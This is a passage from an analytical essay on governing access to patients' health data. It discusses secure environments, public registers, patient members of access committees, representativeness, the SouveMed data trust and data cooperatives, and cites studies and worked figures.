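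A table of averages is easy to check before download, but a trained AI model is much harder to check and may reproduce details of the data it learned from. Moving data into a secure environment also does not retrieve copies held elsewhere. UK Biobank already had a research platform when its volunteers' data appeared for sale. There seem to be no good figures comparing leaks from secure environments with leaks from ordinary file sharing, although fewer copies can reasonably be expected to mean fewer leaks. A secure environment limits what the company can do with the data, but it does not give the patient any say.

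A public register gives the gallbladder patient information instead. Access bodies must publish each application soon after it arrives, so a patients' group could object before the decision. They must also publish every permit or refusal, with reasons for refusals, within 30 working days. But the register will describe projects and datasets, so she may be unable to tell whether her video was included. The register also has to be accurate, and NHS England's description of Palantir's access to patient records was not.

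Most people in the Quebec survey liked the idea of a website about data use, but that does not show that they would visit one. There seems to be no study of whether registers lead patients to opt out or officials to refuse more applications. Registers are probably still worthwhile, because patients' groups and journalists can hardly question a project they don't know about.

### Patients on access committees

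Many research databases have a committee that decides who can use the data, and some committees include patients. *The EuRRECa Project as a Model for Data Access and Governance Policies* describes a committee with patient members for a European project on rare hormonal diseases. The committee checks that an application fits the project's ethics approval and that the applicants are qualified. It also suggests improvements and advises on publishing the results.

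Patients can also have a panel of their own. *A public panel reviews applications and questions applicants* (Campbell, Whitehorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a British panel of six people, including study participants, carers and people with long-term health conditions. Members read plain-language summaries of applications and can question the researchers.

It is much harder to find out whether patients change any decisions. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports what happened to 377 requests for data between November 2017 and January 2019. The committees approved 171 and refused 80, and another 78 lapsed because somebody had not replied for 200 days. In 49 of the 80 refusals, the data did not exist or were irrelevant to the study. The other 31 refusals, 8 per cent of all requests, were for other reasons, and the figures do not show whether patients had any part in them.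 A committee can also improve an application and then approve it, so a low refusal rate would not prove that patients lacked influence. There seems to be no published count of applications that patient members have stopped or changed.

For *If it wasn't for us, there would be no data* (2025), Bedenik, Geaney and colleagues asked people in Ireland about patients' involvement in five online focus groups in 2023. The groups, of seven people each, were for patients and the public, researchers, healthcare professionals, industry, and specialists in data protection and ethics. Participants strongly supported more involvement but disagreed about what it should mean. The patients wanted more power over their data but struggled to say how much. One doubted that she would want to hear about every use.

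A researcher in the Irish study recalled patient representatives on committees who "didn't really understand a lot of what was being said". That could be a reason to choose different patients, or equally a reason for the other members to explain themselves better. A healthcare professional thought it wrong to expect patients to do this work unpaid. Another said that audits and studies often gained approval much faster when patients were involved. This is one person's impression, and patients may have improved the studies or their names may simply have reassured the reviewers. Some of the Swiss registry experts described earlier feared the second possibility when they called a patient's presence an "alibi".

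The study's clearest example of useful advice comes from a clinical trial, where parents who saw the planned schedule warned that their children would never tolerate blood tests first thing in the morning. Patients and families can evidently spot problems that professionals miss, but it is less certain that they could stop a project whose purpose they disliked.

#### Are the representatives representative?

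Some experts interviewed by Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues distrusted patient organisations. One expected completely different answers from a group for rare diseases and a group for cancer. The Irish focus group had a similar weakness, since the team recruited its members through social media and existing patient panels, and few of them were men.

Choosing members at random would not solve this for a small panel. If 5 per cent of patients belong to some minority, the chance that a random panel of six includes at least one of them is:

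1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

About three in four panels would have no such member. A panel would need 59 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including one.

Larger groups can also disagree with each other. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* reports on two citizens' juries that met for three days. Both thought public benefit was a key reason to allow access to records, but one was more cautious and wanted patients to have more control. The answer a hospital gets can therefore depend on which citizens it asks.

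This is a good reason not to treat six patients' approval as the consent of millions, but it does not justify leaving patients off a committee, because the researchers and managers on it do not represent patients either. A patient member does not have to resemble every other patient to ask who will profit from a project or why it needs exact dates. When an application particularly affects one group, such as people with HIV, the committee should also consult some of them.

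Funding can also give patient representatives a conflict of interest. One Irish patient wanted drug companies to give patient organisations more support, since many of these organisations cannot afford to run education programmes. That is understandable, but a representative whose organisation receives money from an applicant should not vote on the application.

### Data trusts

A data trust is an intermediary that manages access to data under agreed rules, although it has no single accepted definition. In some versions, trustees use their own judgement on patients' behalf. Dressle, Riemann and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Data Trust Model (Not Only) for Sleep Research*, instead designed a trust at a German university hospital, called SouveMed, that relies on software. The software compares the terms set by the patient, the hospital and the researcher, and gives access only if they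 all match.

Suppose a patient who has spent a night in the sleep laboratory allows commercial research, but only if companies see combined results. The hospital reserves new recordings for its own researchers for two years. After one year, a company requests her individual recording, and the software rejects the request because it breaks both conditions. A year later, the company submits a program that analyses many recordings on the platform and returns only averages. This request meets both conditions, so the software accepts it without anyone having to contact the patient again.

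The system resembles dynamic consent. Staff would tell patients about it in the clinic, but patients would decide later, online, and could withdraw just as easily. They could also look up which projects had used their data.

The team first asked 14 people what they wanted from such a system. Ten were patients or patients' representatives, and half of these thought it important to hear the results of studies that used their data. Then 22 people, 11 of them patients, evaluated an early version, and 16 people, 10 of them patients, evaluated a later one. Patients' average trust was 4.23 out of 5 both times. The only statistically significant improvement was in researchers' ratings of how well their own part of the system worked.

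A score of 4.23 is high, but each average came from ten patients, who were already very willing to share their data. The study did not compare the data trust with an ordinary hospital database or use it to share real data, and the matching software was unfinished. The survey therefore shows that a few patients liked the design, but it cannot show whether a working data trust would make patients more trusting or protect them better.

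### Patient-owned cooperatives

In a data cooperative, patients deposit copies of their records, choose which projects may use them, and elect the people in charge, usually with one vote per member. MIDATA, founded in Switzerland in 2015, is an early example. Vayena and Blasimme (2017), in *Biomedical Big Data*, see three promising ways to give people more control: direct involvement in governance, new forms of consent, and the right to obtain one's data and take them elsewhere.

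A cooperative depends on that right, because members need copies of their records before they can deposit them. Copies should become easier to get in Europe, where the European Commission is promoting a measure that would let people download their medical information securely, free of charge and in a standard format, according to Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026).

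However, the hospital still has the original. A company that dislikes the cooperative's terms can ask an access body for the hospital's version, unless the members have also opted out. Even then, the company can often manage without them. The earlier example valued a database of n recordings at £10 million × (1 − 1/√n). Suppose a million patients have suitable recordings, and every member of a cooperative refuses to share:

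| Members of the cooperative | Company's loss if all refuse | Loss per member |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £50 | half a penny |
| 500,000 | about £4,100 | less than a penny |
| 990,000 | £90,000 | 9 pence |
| 1,000,000 | £9.99 million | £9.99 |

A cooperative with half of all patients would have almost no bargaining power, because a company could build nearly as good a product with data from the other half. A cooperative of people with a rare disease could have much more, as could one whose members kept symptom diaries that no hospital had. For common conditions, a cooperative may be more useful for giving members a say than for earning them money.

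There seems to be no study showing that a data cooperative has won its members better terms, or how its decisions differ from those of a hospital committee.

### Does the intermediary become a new holder of power?

People who run a trust or a cooperative could misuse patients' data as a hospital manager could, and they may hold records from many hospitals. Timmermann and colleagues warn that powerful people often claim to speak for others, and they don't want a single authority to decide what everyone needs. But Vayena and Blasimme point out that controlling all their own data may be too great a burden for patients. Most patients will need somebody else to do at least part of the work.

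SouveMed's designers tried to avoid the problem by giving the trust no discretion. But someone still has to write the rules that the software applies, such as whether research by a university's spin-off company counts as commercial. Dressle and colleagues expect committees to oversee these rules instead of reviewing each application. That would save time, but a badly written rule could open thousands of records before anyone noticed.

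The European access bodies are intermediaries too. They must have independent staff and publish their decisions. But member states can let a "trusted" data holder, such as a large hospital, assess applications for its own data and recommend a decision. The access body can reject the recommendation, but overworked officials might rarely do so, which would give the hospital back much of the power that the access body was supposed to check.

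An intermediary is less of a threat if patients can see its decisions, replace the people in charge, and take their data elsewhere. Cooperatives do well by this standard in principle, but members who never attend a meeting still benefit from the work of those who do. Timmermann and colleagues identify this as a general difficulty with collective control. If only 50 of a cooperative's 20,000 members come to the annual meeting, a majority of 26 can decide what happens to everyone's data.
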